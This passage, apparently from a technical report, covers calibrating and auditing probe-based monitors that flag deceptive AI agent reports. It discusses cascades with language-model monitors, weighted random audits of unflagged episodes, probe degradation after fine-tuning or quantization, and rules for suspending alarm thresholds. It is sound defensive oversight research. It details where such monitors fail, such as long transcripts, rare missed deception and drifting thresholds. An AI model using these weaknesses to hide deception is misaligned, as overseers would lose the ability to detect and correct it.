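Raghav recommends a second check that uses different information, but the Gemini results suggest that a stronger model can be enough, because Flash read the same prompts as the probe and still helped. Flash was more accurate overall than the probe it supported, while Raghav's language-model monitor had an AUROC of 0.75 against the probe's 0.98. In the Gemini cascade, the language model decides the uncertain cases by itself, whereas Raghav's text detector could only veto the probe's alarms. Text monitors also lose accuracy on long transcripts. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues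 (2026) found that a monitor based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely separated malicious from benign transcripts above 50,000 tokens.

When a probe flags a claim in an agent's report as possibly deceptive, a sensible second check would compare the claim with the tool results it describes. This gives the checker a short, specific question instead of the whole transcript, but none of these studies tested such a check with a probe.

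### Auditing episodes that raised no alarm

Reviewers label flagged episodes as part of their normal work, but using those labels to update the threshold would set it far too high. In the example, the 100 false alarms are the top 1% of benign scores. A threshold that only 1% of those 100 exceed would flag one benign episode in 10,000, and if the scores are normally distributed, detection would fall from 80% to 29%. Repeating the update would raise the threshold again.

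Labels from flagged episodes alone would also make the detection rate appear to be 100%.

The operator therefore also needs to review a random sample of unflagged episodes. If reviewers check 300 of the 9,892 unflagged episodes in the example, the operator can estimate the score distribution for all traffic by counting each of those 300 about 33 times (9,892/300) and each flagged episode once. The operator can then refit the threshold on the benign reviewed episodes, using these weights.

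A random audit is much less useful for finding rare deception. A sample of 300 episodes has a 6% chance of including at least one of the two deceptive episodes that the alarm missed. If reviewers find no deception in the sample, the 95% upper limit on the share of deceptive episodes is still about 1%, or 99 missed episodes.

Sampling more heavily just below the threshold helps, as long as the operator weights the results to correct for it. For example, reviewers could check 100 of the 400 highest-scoring unflagged episodes and 100 of the other 9,492. Each bad episode found in the first group would then count as 4, and each one found in the second as about 95. Reviewing only episodes just below the threshold would miss a reversal, in which bad episodes have the lowest scores.

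It is also better to mix audited episodes into the ordinary queue and hide the score until the reviewer has made a first judgment. Otherwise reviewers may assume that an episode without an alarm is fine.

### Events that void a threshold

Some changes should void a threshold immediately, without waiting for an audit. The best evidence for this comes from model updates. Duan trained probes for four properties, such as harmful requests and personal information, on two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Duan then updated the models in 12 ways and tested the original probes on the updated models, across 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and training run.

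After quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. After fine-tuning with small added weight matrices, it fell by that much in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the model was also quantized. About one in seven fine-tuned cases ended with an AUROC below 0.70.

The damage depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for refusal probes. AUROC also understated the effect on an alarm with a strict threshold. For high-stakes requests, median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but median detection at a 1% false positive rate fell by almost 12 percentage points.

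*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports much smaller changes in ranking. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to further-trained versions of those models, in some cases trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On the main test set, AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

The false positive rates changed more, and an operator who checked only AUROC would have missed this and approved the update. At their default threshold, a logit of 0, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

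The two studies differ in their models, training methods and the tokens they scored, so it is unclear why ranking got so much worse in Duan's. Neither tested deception or agents, but both support checking the probe after any change to the model's weights. Tsatsos's results show why that check has to include the threshold. Duan could partly predict which probes would fail, which helps an operator decide what to test first.

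For changes other than model updates, the case rests mostly on the experiments with context and length described earlier. A reasonable set of rules is:

| Change | Why the old threshold may be wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New or fine-tuned model | The same text produces different activations | Replay the calibration set, then collect new episodes |
| Quantized model | Scores may move slightly | Replay a sample and compare the scores |
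| New tool | The calibration set has no turns that follow its results | Collect benign episodes that use it |
| Changed system prompt, chat format or handling of reasoning | Later activations depend on this text | Replay in the new format, then collect new episodes |
| Higher context limit, or a new way of shortening old turns | Episodes reach new depths or lose part of their history | Mark the affected episodes until there is benign data for them |
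| New probe, layer or aggregation rule | Scores are on a different scale | Calibrate again from the start |

Replaying old transcripts is quick, but it can't show how an updated agent will behave. The new model may write longer reports or call tools in a different order, so the operator also needs episodes from the new model.

### When to suspend a threshold

The operator should write the rule for suspending a threshold in advance, since an empty queue gives nobody a reason to act. For the invented example, the operator could suspend the threshold if any of these happens:

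- The model, tools, prompt, context limit or probe changes in one of the ways listed in the table.
- The weekly number of alarms falls below 78 or rises above 138. The expected number is 108, and these limits are three standard deviations away if episodes are independent.
- The alarm misses 18 or more of 50 known deceptive test cases. At 80% detection, the chance of this is below 1%.

The lower limit on alarms is essential because it catches downward drift that looks like good behaviour. Related episodes make the alarm count vary more than this calculation assumes, so an operator should widen the limits to match the variation seen in past weeks. A real rise in deception can also push the count above the upper limit, so reviewers should read the new alarms before anyone refits the threshold.

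The test cases are needed because the number of alarms barely changes when a probe stops separating deceptive exchanges from benign ones. They have to include recent context, since replaying the same saved transcripts through an unchanged model gives the same scores every week, however much the live traffic has changed. The operator can place each deceptive exchange after a benign history from the current week, as in the matched-depth test.

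The monitor should keep running while its threshold is suspended. Alarms can still trigger a review, but they should no longer stop an agent automatically, and nobody should treat the absence of an alarm as evidence of good behaviour. Reviewers should audit more unflagged episodes during this period, and agents that can do serious damage need another check, such as human approval for risky actions. The operator can restore the threshold after refitting it on current benign episodes and confirming its error rates on episodes not used in the fit.
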